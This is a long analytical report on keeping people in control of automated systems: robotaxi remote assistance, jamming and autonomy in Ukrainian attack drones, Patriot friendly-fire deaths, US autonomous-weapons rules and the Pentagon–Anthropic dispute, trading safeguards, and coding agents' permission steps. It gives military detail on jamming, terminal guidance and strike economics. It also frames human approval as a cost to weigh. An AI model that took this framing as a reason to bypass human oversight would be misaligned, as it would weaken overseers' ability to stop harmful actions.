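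The confirmation step delayed cars during the surge, but it is unclear whether the delays were worthwhile because Waymo has not published how many confirmations corrected a car that was about to make a mistake. Preventing even one serious crash might have justified having human agents check. Waymo seems to have thought the cars could operate with fewer checks, since it described the confirmation rule as a precaution from its early deployment that it was now adjusting to its larger scale.

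### What Waymo changed

Waymo can now mark a region as having a blackout, which gives every car there the context it lacked in December and reduces the need to confirm each crossing. The company also set up an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. This moves part of the task from approval to supervision, because people can describe the situation once for a whole region instead of answering the same question at hundreds of intersections. The change removes much of the delay while keeping people involved, although a mistaken mark could mislead many cars at once.

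Waymo told city supervisors in March 2026 that it had improved its staffing for major incidents, but gave no numbers, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). Supervisors also asked about relying on agents in the Philippines, and a Waymo manager replied that the agents' location had played no part in the failure. This is plausible, because the distance adds only a tenth of a second each way to a wait of several minutes. The number of agents free to answer may have contributed, however. A 2024 California law gave companies until July 1, 2026 to staff a phone line that connects emergency workers to a person within 30 seconds.

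Other companies handle overload differently. Zoox monitors how busy its remote staff are and can reduce the number of available robotaxis, which protects response times but leaves fewer cars for riders. Aurora requires its trucks to remain safe if nobody answers, for instance by pulling off the freeway. That works less well in a gridlocked city, where a car may have nowhere to pull over and may block an ambulance if it stops, even when stopping is the safest choice for the car itself.

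Hiring enough agents for the worst hour would leave most of them idle the rest of the year. On ordinary days, each ride takes less than two minutes of agent time, so a competitor would save little by doing without agents. The San Francisco failure gives companies a stronger reason to reduce how often cars must wait for a person than to eliminate remote help.

That reason becomes stronger as the fleets grow. According to *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026), Waymo had roughly 4,000 cars by October 2026 and reportedly aims for 8,000 by the end of that year and 20,000 by the end of 2027. At February's ratio, 20,000 cars would have about 470 agents on duty. That many agents would handle random variation even better than 70 do, as long as the cars' problems remained unrelated. A power cut or an earthquake would still cause many requests at once, and how long the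 cars stood still would depend mainly on how many problems they could solve without waiting for an answer.

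## Attack drones and weapons that must act faster than a person

A robotaxi that needs help can usually stop and wait, but an attack drone has a draining battery and an enemy trying to cut its link to the pilot. Sometimes the pilot loses that link, and sometimes the link works but events move faster than a person can respond. Armies often treat both problems as reasons for autonomy, but they have different remedies. A cable can restore a broken link and keep the pilot in control, but it can't make the pilot react sooner.

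### How jamming breaks direct control

Most of the small attack drones in Ukraine are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers by hand while watching live video from the drone's camera. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by Kateryna Bondar for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), explains that the pilot has to control the drone's tilt, turn and thrust continuously, so losing the radio link for even a few seconds can end the attack.

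A jammer broadcasts powerful noise on the frequencies the drone uses, so the drone cannot pick out the pilot's signal. A jammer closer to the drone than the pilot is has an advantage, because radio signals in open air weaken with the square of the distance. A drone 5 kilometers from its pilot and 200 meters from a jammer of equal power receives the noise 625 times as strongly as the commands.

Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that cover a radius of roughly 200 to 300 meters, according to CSIS, and use larger systems to jam wider areas. A drone pilot therefore tends to lose control near the target, where small corrections matter most. A drone flying at 20 meters a second takes 12.5 seconds to cross the last 250 meters, and in that time a truck moving at 30 kilometers an hour travels about 100 meters.

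Pilots also lose the signal when hills or buildings block it, and sometimes when their own side's jammers interfere. CSIS adds that pilots can face delays of two to three seconds. Someone operating a robot arm can cope with such a delay by making a move and waiting to see the result, but that does not work against a moving truck.

### Keeping the pilot with a cable

A fiber-optic drone unreels a thin glass fiber behind it as it flies. The fiber carries video and commands as light, which a radio jammer cannot affect, so the pilot keeps direct control until impact. Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*, reported in September that fiber-optic drones had risen from about 20 percent to 70 percent of the drones Ukraine's National Guard used.

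The National Guard is only one part of Ukraine's forces, and its choice may reflect price and supply as well as performance. A drone can also carry both a cable and automatic guidance. Still, jamming did not force these units to give up direct control, even in a war where losing has severe consequences.

The cable limits how far the drone can fly, it can snag or break, and its reel adds weight. The pilot needs as much skill as before and still has to stay within reach of the front. *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine*, from the Royal United Services Institute in London, describes Russian forces using drones to search systematically for Ukrainian drone pilots. Hit rates don't include pilots who are found and killed, but an army has to count those deaths when deciding how to control its drones.

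### Letting the drone fly the last stretch

Automatic guidance takes over the steering, but the pilot still chooses the target. With VGI-9, a widely used Ukrainian system that CSIS describes, the pilot flies to the area by hand, finds a target in the video and locks on to it. A computer on the drone then tracks the target in the camera image and steers toward it without the radio. If the radio link still works, the pilot can make small corrections. Ukrainian systems lock on from about a kilometer away on average, well outside a 300-meter jamming zone.

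CSIS gives these success rates, from which the average number of drones per hit follows:

| | Drones that hit | Drones needed per hit |
|---|---|---|
| Steered by hand, typical | 10–20% | 5–10 |
| Steered by hand, highly skilled pilot | 30–50% | 2–3.3 |
| Automatic guidance after a person picks the target | 70–80% | 1.3–1.4 |

One company sells a guidance module for $50 to $100, and operators learn to use such systems in a day or less. If a drone without the module costs $500 and hits its target 15 percent of the time, each hit costs about $3,300. If adding a $100 module raises the hit rate to 75 percent, each hit costs $800.

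These rates come from interviews with Ukrainian officers, pilots and manufacturers, not from a trial of both kinds of drone against the same targets under the same jamming. CSIS reports that people from several military organizations and companies agreed on the rates, but some of those companies make guidance systems. Pilots may also have saved the scarce guided drones for the clearest targets. In *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo–Ukrainian War* (2025), Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of RUSI estimate from fieldwork that 60 to 80 percent of Ukrainian FPV drones failed to reach their targets, depending on the pilot's skill and the part of the front. This is a partial check on the CSIS figures. It implies a somewhat higher success rate than CSIS gives for typical pilots, although a drone can reach its target without destroying it, and it does not test the much higher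 rate for guided drones.

Compared with a highly skilled pilot, guidance improves the hit rate by a factor of 1.4 to 2.7, rather than the 3.5 or more that the typical figures suggest. Some of the benefit therefore comes from making up for skill that many pilots lack. Guidance usually brings the drone to the right tank or trench but may miss the weak spot that a good pilot would aim for, a difference that a simple hit rate doesn't capture.

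In both cases a person chooses the target, so the comparison measures the performance lost to human steering but doesn't measure any loss from human judgment. Moving from direct to supervisory control appears to recover most of the loss. But once the drone has locked on and jamming has cut the link, nobody can call it off. At 20 meters a second, the last kilometer takes 50 seconds, which is long enough for an ambulance to stop beside the target.

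Ukraine bought 10,000 drones with AI guidance in 2024, about half a percent of the nearly 2 million drones it built. Bondar estimated that the military wanted at least half of the drones it bought in 2025 to have AI guidance (Breaking Defense, 2025). In June 2025, *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (Institute for the Study of War) still found only limited AI functions on Ukrainian or Russian drones. A year later, *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (Valle, 2026) described pilots who still flew by hand, while neural networks recognized objects and steered the final approach.

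Automatic guidance has spread most among drones that fly too far to be controlled by cable. RSIS (2026), a research school in Singapore, describes Ukrainian strike drones with ranges of 30 to 200 kilometers that home in semi-autonomously on Russian supply convoys. It says their large-scale use since late 2025 has begun to shift the initiative toward Ukraine. These reports show what the armies adopted, but they give no hit rates more recent than the 2025 figures.

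### Letting the drone pick the target

A target lock doesn't help if the pilot loses the link before finding a target. A drone that selects its own target could still attack. Bondar (2026) concludes in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* that Russia has "likely" used a fully autonomous drone, the V2U, in combat.

Ukrainian analysts examined intercepted V2U drones and found none of the radio parts an operator would need to control them, but did find a computer able to run software that recognizes objects and makes decisions. That hardware would also suit a drone that flies to preset coordinates, so the V2Us' behavior is stronger evidence of autonomy. Bondar reports that they fly through jammed areas, select targets independently and use visual markings to coordinate as a group.

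CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, which Bondar wrote with Matt Mande in 2026, is less consistent. It says that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone and that Russia has come closest, but later says Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. Both statements can be true if "end-to-end" means the drone also plans its route and decides how to strike. On either reading, a V2U without a radio is fully autonomous after launch because nobody can stop it, although people still decide where to send it.

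Bondar gives no hit rate for the V2U, so the case does not show that machines get better results when they choose the targets. Russia kept developing the drone despite civilian casualties. What an army loses by keeping a person in charge depends partly on how much weight it gives such errors.

Suppose, with invented figures, that people choose the targets for 100 drones, and 60 hit military targets while 1 hits civilians. If the machine chooses instead, drones that lose their link to the operator can still attack, so 75 hit military targets, but 6 hit civilians. If an army counts one point for each military target hit and subtracts *p* points for each strike on civilians, keeping people in control lowers its score by 15 − 5*p* points. This is a loss when *p* is below 3 and a gain when *p* is above 3. Two armies with identical drones can therefore reach opposite conclusions, and the one that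 cares less about civilians gains more from full autonomy.

### Drone racing as a test of speed

Hit rates in Ukraine mix the effects of lost links, slow reactions and poor training. Drone racing isolates the effect of reaction speed, because the radio works without jamming and the pilots are among the best in the world.

In *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (2023), Elia Kaufmann and colleagues raced their autonomous system, Swift, against three human champions. Swift had learned to fly by trial and error in simulation, and steered using only the camera, motion sensors and computer on the drone. Each race was three laps of a 75-meter indoor course with seven gates. The pilots had a week to practice and flew drones similar to Swift's in weight and thrust. Swift won 15 of the 25 races, and its fastest time beat the best human time by half a second.

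Much of Swift's advantage came from its lower latency. Kaufmann and colleagues put the delay between sensing and acting at 40 milliseconds for Swift and about 220 for expert pilots. A drone flying at 20 meters a second travels 3.6 meters in the extra 180 milliseconds. Swift also measured its own acceleration directly, whereas the pilots had only the video, but Swift's camera took 30 pictures a second, compared with 120 for theirs. Eight of Swift's ten losses followed a collision with a gate or the other drone, and two came from flying more slowly.

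A team from Delft University of Technology won a larger contest in Abu Dhabi in April 2025. In the event for autonomous drones, its drone flew two laps of a 170-meter course in 17 seconds, an average of 72 kilometers an hour. It then won a knockout tournament against human pilots, including three former world champions of the Drone Champions League. The drone used a single forward-facing camera and reached 95.8 kilometers an hour. The Delft team raced at an event that others had organized, whereas Kaufmann and colleagues had mapped their track with an external measuring system to tune Swift's simulation.

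Both contests compare full autonomy with direct control, and the machine did better in both. The gates are fixed, and flying through them requires no legal judgment. A person could choose the course in advance and let the program fly it without slowing the lap. Racing is therefore good evidence against human steering at high speed, but it provides little evidence about having people choose targets, unless that choice also has to be made within seconds.

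### The Patriot deaths of 2003

Defending against missiles does require decisions that fast. The US Army's Patriot system tracks objects by radar, classifies them by features such as speed and flight path, and flags those that appear to be threats. Depending on the mode, either the crew launches the interceptors or the system launches them unless the crew stops it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriots killed three allied airmen in two incidents.

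On March 23 a battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet as it returned to base, killing Kevin Main and David Williams. The system had classified the plane as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and showed it heading straight for the battery. The British board of inquiry reported in 2004 that the battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They checked for the electronic signal that identifies friendly aircraft, received none and fired in self-defense.

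The crew had little other information. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed, and the battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could not see wider air traffic. The inquiry also found that the criteria for classifying a missile were too broad, because they covered weapons from around the world and not just those Iraq was likely to have. Training had taught crews to react quickly and trust the system, but had not taught them to recognize false alarms. The inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the plane as it changed course.

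On April 2 a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 it had mistaken for a ballistic missile, killing the pilot, Nathan White. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), a commander saw what looked like an incoming missile and ordered the launchers to be made ready. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as they were ready.

The crew that fired on the Tornado had to approve the launch and the later crew did not, yet both failed in much the same way. A person can correct a machine only by having information it lacks or by interpreting the same information better. The first crew saw the machine's classification, ran one check and had no independent view of the sky, so their approval added delay but almost no information.

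In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance. It described the system as largely automatic and called for more operator involvement. It noted that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties while Patriots engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. With so many more sorties than missiles, even a very accurate classifier is dangerous. If it mistook one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would raise about four false alarms alongside the nine real threats.

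Patriot's designers built it for heavy missile attacks, in which a delay could lead to many deaths. In Iraq in 2003, a slower response to some alarms would probably have been better. The same approval step can therefore greatly reduce performance in one battle and improve it in another, and the crew would need to know which kind of battle it was in.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, sets the American rules. It requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." It does not require a person to approve every attack. Michael Horowitz, who led the Pentagon office behind the revision, said the directive did not prohibit any particular weapon, according to Breaking Defense (2023).

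The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Senior officials must approve most such weapons before formal development and again before fielding. Developers must test them under realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or ask the operator.

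The directive exempts several kinds of weapon from the two senior reviews, including weapons that attack only targets a person has selected. It also exempts systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, provided that an operator supervises them and they target objects rather than people. The directive does not apply at all to munitions that a person guides by hand over a wire.

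The directive would therefore treat the responses to jamming very differently. It would not apply to a fiber-optic drone that a pilot steers to impact. A drone like those with VGI-9, which attacks a target the pilot has picked, would not need the senior reviews, but a V2U would need both of them. A Patriot defending a base against missiles would generally be exempt if a crew supervised it, although the deaths of 2003 show how little such supervision can involve.

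Liang (2026) points out in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that "appropriate levels" has never had a clear definition. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved draft rules that would partly address this. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and end an attack, and the military would keep records of how the weapon selected its targets. The draft also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. It was uncertain whether Congress would pass the rules.

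President Trump ordered the Pentagon on June 5 to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* puts the deadline in early September. The dispute over the update starts with how to define an autonomous weapon. CSIS argues that the definition should cover the software that assigns targets to many drones, because the decision to kill may be made there. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) calls for an update rather than an overhaul.

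### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The directive governs the Pentagon, but suppliers can seek stricter limits by contract, as Anthropic did. It loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and for mass surveillance of Americans, according to the court opinion quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

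In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On February 24 he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept similar terms, and the company refused. In early March Hegseth declared Anthropic's model, Claude, a significant supply-chain risk, and the department ordered it removed within 180 days.

In a statement on February 26, Amodei called partly autonomous weapons such as those in Ukraine vital and said that fully autonomous ones might prove necessary, but that current AI models were not reliable enough to run them. The Pentagon held that the law, not a contractor, should set the limits. Its chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, said that the department did not want to develop autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, but did want to use Claude for all lawful purposes. By those accounts,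 the two sides disagreed about who could rule out fully autonomous weapons run by Claude, though neither was asking for them immediately.

On September 25, 2026, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a security risk, Reuters reported in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion. It accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026). In August, a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

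On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of bad motive. Anthropic also argues that the secretary skipped the notice and the chance to respond that Congress required. The ruling still stood in mid-November.

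The dispute shows that a customer can heavily penalize a supplier for insisting on human control. But no enemy had gained an advantage from Anthropic's limits, and the ruling did not decide whether Claude could select targets reliably.

### How far armies have moved

By late 2026, fighting a direct opponent had pushed much of the drone war from direct control toward supervisory control, but there was good evidence of a weapon going beyond supervisory control only for the V2U. Ukraine's first attack without infantry, near Kharkiv in December 2024, used dozens of ground robots and FPV drones, but CSIS notes that people operated them all remotely. In September 2026, the Ukrainian news agency UNN reported in *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* that AI helps drones navigate and recognize targets under jamming but cannot yet fully replace the operator.

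The United States is preparing for more autonomous warfare. Peniston (2026), in *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'*, reported the announcement of a new combatant command in September, and Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported the deadlines for setting it up. The plan shows that the Pentagon takes autonomous weapons seriously, but it doesn't determine whether people will choose the weapons' targets.

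Besides jamming, staffing gives armies a strong reason to stop steering drones by hand. According to CSIS, a single FPV strike takes three to six people, including a pilot, a sensor operator, an engineer and a commander who decides whether to attack. Choosing the target is a small part of that work. If Ukraine used 300,000 drones a month, in line with the "hundreds of thousands" that CSIS reports, and a person spent one minute approving each target, about seven people would have to be on duty at any moment. Attacks come in bursts, so the job would take more people than that, but still far fewer than now fly the drones.

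An army that automates the flying gains little more by also letting the drone choose its targets, as long as a person can see the target and answer in time. It gains more where the link to the operator fails before anyone has found a target, or where a missile will arrive within seconds. Decades ago, armies accepted missile defenses that can fire on their own. In the jammed areas of Ukraine, the Russian V2U drone has no radio through which a person could approve its target, while Ukraine's National Guard now relies mainly on drones that a pilot steers through a cable.

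## Automated trading

On electronic stock exchanges, firms win and lose some trades by a few millionths of a second. In the early 2000s, people on trading floors and at desks still handled most financial market transactions. Firms that compete on speed have since handed individual trading decisions to computers, while people choose the strategies, set limits and step in when something breaks.

### How an order reaches the exchange

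An exchange keeps an order book for each stock, a list of offers to buy or sell a number of shares at a stated price. Orders with the best price trade first, and when prices are equal, the earliest order trades first. *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) describes the path an order takes. The trading firm's computer sends a message through the exchange's firewall to a gateway, which checks and translates it. A sequencer puts the messages from all the gateways into a single queue for each stock. The matching engine takes them one at a time and either makes a trade or adds the order to the book. The exchange then notifies the firms involved and publishes the change.

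Because the engine handles messages one at a time, firms that react to the same news almost simultaneously get different results. Suppose a firm is offering shares at £10.00 when a jump in stock-index futures in Chicago makes them worth £10.02. The firm sends a message to cancel its offer, while other firms send orders to buy at the old price. Nobody trades if the cancellation arrives first, but if a buy order does, the buyer gains 2 pence a share at the seller's expense, even though both had the same information. Traders call this latency arbitrage.

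### Races lasting millionths of a second

Ordinary market data omit failed attempts to trade or cancel, so researchers could see only the winning trade in a race. Aquilina and colleagues obtained the London Stock Exchange's full message traffic for 350 large companies over 43 trading days in 2015, about 2.2 billion messages. These included the replies to firms whose orders or cancellations had come too late. A single clock at the firewall timestamped every message to within about a microsecond (a millionth of a second).

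An event counted as a race when at least two participants acted on the same stock, at the same price and on the same side, at nearly the same time, and at least one succeeded and at least one failed. Either all of the participants were trying to trade, or some were trying to trade and others were trying to cancel orders.

Each of the 100 largest stocks had an average of 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds. Races made up about 22 percent of trading volume in these stocks, or 44 percent if the definition of a race allowed gaps of up to 3 milliseconds. Six firms won 82 percent of the races.

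An average race was worth only about £2. But firms that post offers have to charge everyone slightly more to cover their losses in races, and Aquilina and colleagues estimate that eliminating races would cut investors' cost of trading by 17 percent. They estimate the total at stake in races in stock markets worldwide at about $5 billion a year, or between $2.3 billion and $8.4 billion depending on how they define a race. The global figure is rough because they extrapolated it from nine weeks of trading in one country.

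More recent data from Chicago are consistent with this. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026) examines futures orders that arrived within microseconds of each other and treats races as the leading explanation, but the public data don't include the failed attempts that would confirm it.

The expert drone pilots who raced against Swift took about 220 milliseconds to react, at least 22,000 times the usual winning margin in a trading race. A trader who also had to read and judge a proposed order would take longer. A firm using approval control would therefore lose practically every race against automated rivals, however good its screens or network.

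However, this loss is relative to rivals. If every firm had to wait equally long, one of them would still win each race, and other investors would be no worse off. Under one proposed reform, frequent batch auctions, the exchange would collect orders for a short interval and match them together, so arriving a microsecond earlier would earn nothing. Automation made trading much cheaper, but Aquilina and colleagues note that most of the decline in costs came between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, before firms measured the race in microseconds.

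### The flash crash of May 6, 2010

On May 6, 2010, US share prices plunged and recovered within about half an hour. Staff of the two federal market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), reconstructed the events in a report. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes that report at length.

At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts (futures on the S&P 500 stock index) worth a total of about $4.1 billion. It used a program designed to keep its sales at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

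High-frequency traders and other intermediaries bought many of the contracts at first, but they avoid holding large positions. Kirilenko and colleagues found that their combined net holdings never exceeded 6,000 contracts, so they could not absorb such a sale for long. When they resold contracts to one another, trading volume rose, which raised the program's sales target. If 100,000 contracts changed hands in a minute, for example, the target would be 9,000 a minute, even if few of those trades involved anyone who wanted to keep the contracts.

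By 2:45:28 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts. Outstanding buy orders had fallen to fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 percent of the level at the start of the day. At that moment, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago exchange paused E-mini trading for five seconds. The safeguard acts when a cascade of orders would push the price beyond a preset range. Firms could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but they could not trade until the exchange reopened the market with an auction. The price then stabilized and began to recover. The sell program kept running until 2:51, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

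Individual stocks had no equivalent pause across all US exchanges. The Joint CFTC-SEC Advisory Committee's *Recommendations Regarding Regulation of Trading in Equity Securities* (2011) describes how many trading systems had shut down automatically until senior staff could review and reset them. With so few buyers left, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities were made at prices at least 60 percent away from their levels a few minutes earlier. Most prices had recovered by 3:08.

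The sell program ran for 19 minutes, long enough for a person to see prices falling and stop it. But more human review at every firm would not necessarily have helped, because each firm that paused its own system protected itself but removed a possible buyer. *SEC CFTC issues report on May 6 2010* (2010) reprints the official report's lessons, including a warning that a crisis can develop when many participants withdraw at once. The exchange's pause worked differently because it stopped the selling as well as the buying.

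### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about 10 percent of trading in listed US stocks, lost control of its software on August 1, 2012. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the failure to a router that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges.

In late July Knight installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers. A technician missed the eighth, and nobody checked the work. The new code reused a flag that had once activated a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. Power Peg originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when it filled an order. In 2005 Knight moved the counting to another part of the software and did not retest Power Peg.

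When the market opened at 9:30 a.m., seven servers worked correctly. The eighth activated Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it received no signal that an order was complete. The router produced over 4 million trades in 154 stocks from 212 customer orders. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unintended purchases, had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it did not own, and lost more than $460 million.

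Staff had several chances to notice the problem. From 8:01 a.m. an internal system sent 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. At the opening, senior staff saw large positions building up in an account with a $2 million limit. The monitoring screen did not display the limit, fell behind when trading was heavy, and could not stop orders. The account also mixed positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the large ones came from.

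They also had no instructions on when to disconnect a faulty system, so they tried to repair it while it was trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven working servers, and those servers then activated Power Peg too. They took about 45 minutes to stop the orders.

If the positions built up at a steady rate, they grew by about $2.5 million a second, and an automatic block at the account's $2 million limit would have stopped the orders within about a second. People could not have reacted that quickly after 9:30, so in this case human control was most useful before trading started. They had an hour and a half to act on the first email and several days to check the installation. SEC investigators concluded that a simple check by a second person could have prevented the loss.

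### Controls that act at machine speed

Regulators responded to these failures by requiring firms and exchanges to set limits in advance and enforce them automatically, not by requiring a person to approve each trade.

| Control | What sets it off | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trade risk limit | An order that would exceed a capital limit or appears to be a mistake | The broker's system rejects the order |
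| Kill switch | A loss limit, a position limit or a person's command | The system stops sending orders |
| Single-stock pause | A 10 percent price move within five minutes | All US markets stop trading the stock for at least five minutes |
| Price band | A price too far from the recent average | Trading continues, but only within the band |
| Market-wide halt | A large fall in a stock index | All stock trading stops |

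The SEC introduced the single-stock pause within weeks of the flash crash. In 2011, the Joint CFTC-SEC Advisory Committee noted that one mistaken trade could halt trading in a stock for five minutes, and that the pause came too late to prevent that trade. The committee therefore recommended adding price bands, with a pause only if normal trading did not resume soon. It also suggested cutting the first market-wide halt from as long as an hour to as little as ten minutes. The United States now uses both price bands for individual stocks and market-wide halts.

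SEC Rule 15c3-5 covers brokers with direct access to an exchange. Their systems must block orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, have a price or size that looks wrong, or appear to be duplicates. The chief executive must certify the controls every year. The SEC adopted the rule in November 2010, so it already applied to Knight when its router failed. Knight paid $12 million to settle the first case brought under the rule (SEC, 2013). It had automatic shutdowns for certain strategies in one trading group, but none for the router.

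These are all forms of supervisory control, and most bind competitors equally. A trading halt stops every firm at once, and every broker with market access must check its orders, so a firm doesn't fall behind its competitors by obeying. But the access rule lets brokers choose their own limits, so it provides less protection if those limits are too high.

### How well the controls work

On May 2, 2022, a mistaken order at Citigroup in London was subject to both human approval and automatic limits. The UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) describes a trader who meant to sell $58 million of shares but typed the amount into the wrong field, creating a $444 billion order. The software showed 711 warnings in one window, with only the first 18 lines visible. The trader overrode every warning that could be overridden, then clicked "OK" on a final confirmation that showed a total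 of about $196 billion.

Blocks that the trader could not override stopped $255 billion of the order. The rest went to a program designed to sell it gradually over the day, and other automatic controls suspended a further $163 billion. The trader noticed the problem and canceled what remained 14 minutes after placing the order. By then, Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares and lost $48 million, and an index of European shares had fallen by just over 4 percent. The staff who were supposed to monitor such orders did not escalate 284 alerts, and a second team emailed them 20 minutes after the trader canceled.

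The automatic limits performed far better than the people but were too loose. Citigroup allowed up to $2 billion for each stock in the order. Its New York desk had used a hard limit on an order's total value since 2013, but the London desk had none. The Bank of England's *Final notice from BoE and PRA to Citigroup Global Markets Limited* concludes that such a limit would have stopped the entire order.

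The evidence on trading halts is less clear. South Korea uses a "sidecar", a five-minute suspension of computer-driven orders in one direction, triggered when index futures move sharply. People can still place orders by hand. *Korea's sidecar system faces test as triggers hit record high* (Lee, 2026) reports that the main Korean market had used it 43 times that year by July 30, compared with 26 times during the 2008 financial crisis. On July 28 and 29, prices kept falling after the sidecar until a market-wide halt stopped all trading. *How Kospi Circuit Breakers Halt Trading* (Silva, 2026) reports that both of the country's stock markets halted for 20 minutes on October 15.

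Critics told Lee that orders build up during the five-minute suspension and arrive all at once afterward, and that investors rush to sell when a suspension looks likely. The United States abandoned its sidecar in 1999, after the SEC found that halts could interfere with price setting. Others said Korean shares fell because they had risen too far. Sidecars take effect on the worst days, so the falls that followed do not prove that the sidecars failed. The five-second pause in 2010 worked when buyers had briefly disappeared, but a pause cannot bring back buyers who think shares are overpriced.

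Price bands can also block trades that reflect real news. Participants at an SEC roundtable in September 2026 warned that proposed limits for round-the-clock trading could leave stocks at unrealistic prices (Clancy, 2026, *Limit band risks stale prices in 24/7 markets, SEC warned*).

### Where trading differs from other work

Trading is the clearest case so far of competition removing people from individual decisions, but it is unusual in several ways. Each decision is narrow and numerical, and a firm can learn almost immediately whether it was right. Aquilina and colleagues measured the profit on each race one second later and found that about 20 percent of races had lost money. A company that hands hiring or legal advice to a machine may wait years for comparable evidence. Few other jobs have limits as simple as a maximum position in dollars, or a central gateway where a rule can stop every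 competitor's actions. Exchanges can also cancel some trades afterward, as they did in 2010 with trades priced more than 60 percent away from a reference price.

Even in finance, machines replaced people mainly in the fastest decisions. In both the flash crash and the Citigroup error, the seller chose what to sell and left the timing to software. People still improve some trading. The New York Stock Exchange is the only one of 13 US exchanges that still uses human floor traders, according to the University at Buffalo School of Management's *Not so fast, robots* (2023). It closed its floor in March 2020 because of COVID-19. *Does Floor Trading Matter?* (Brogaard, Ringgenberg and Roesch, 2025) compared the affected stocks with similar ones elsewhere. Without the floor traders, who had not needed to approve what the algorithms did, the gap between buying and selling prices widened and pricing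 errors grew.

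## Software agents that wait for people

A software agent is a language model that acts through tools, for example by editing files, running programs or sending messages. Requests to software agents are much vaguer than those of a trading firm, which can state most of what it wants from a program as a few numbers, such as a price and a maximum loss. After the user types a request, the agent works for a few seconds or a few hours, then stops until the user replies. The agent often works so fast that the user's reading and deciding take up most of the time. If human control reduces performance more as machines improve, the effect should be easy to see here. In 2026 Anthropic published several studies of how its agents and their users divide the work.

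### Three reasons to stop

Suppose an online shop charges some customers tax twice, and a developer asks a coding agent to fix the problem. The agent reads the code, runs tests and finds the mistake. It then asks whether to also refund the overcharged customers. The developer says yes, so the agent writes a program to issue the refunds and asks for permission to run it on the live payment system. After issuing the refunds, the agent hands over the corrected code, and the developer reads the changes before the shop starts using them.

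Only the permission step is purely a safety control. The agent asks about refunds to clarify the goal, and without asking it would have to guess, like the copilot that had to land a spacecraft without seeing the flags. The final review can stop a dangerous change, but it is also an ordinary quality check that developers did on one another's code long before AI agents existed.

Suppose this session lasts an hour. The agent works for 12 minutes and waits 10 minutes for the answer about refunds, 8 for permission and 30 for the review. It is idle 80 percent of the time, and without any waiting the session would run five times as fast. Dropping only the permission step would make it about 15 percent faster. The session's total idle time therefore greatly overstates how much the safety control slows the session.

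Real sessions also stop mostly for reasons other than permission. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and breaks its use into turns. A turn begins when Claude starts working and ends when it finishes, asks something or the user interrupts. From a sample of 500,000 completed turns, Anthropic lists the most common reasons why Claude stopped:

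| Reason | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather test results or diagnostic information | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
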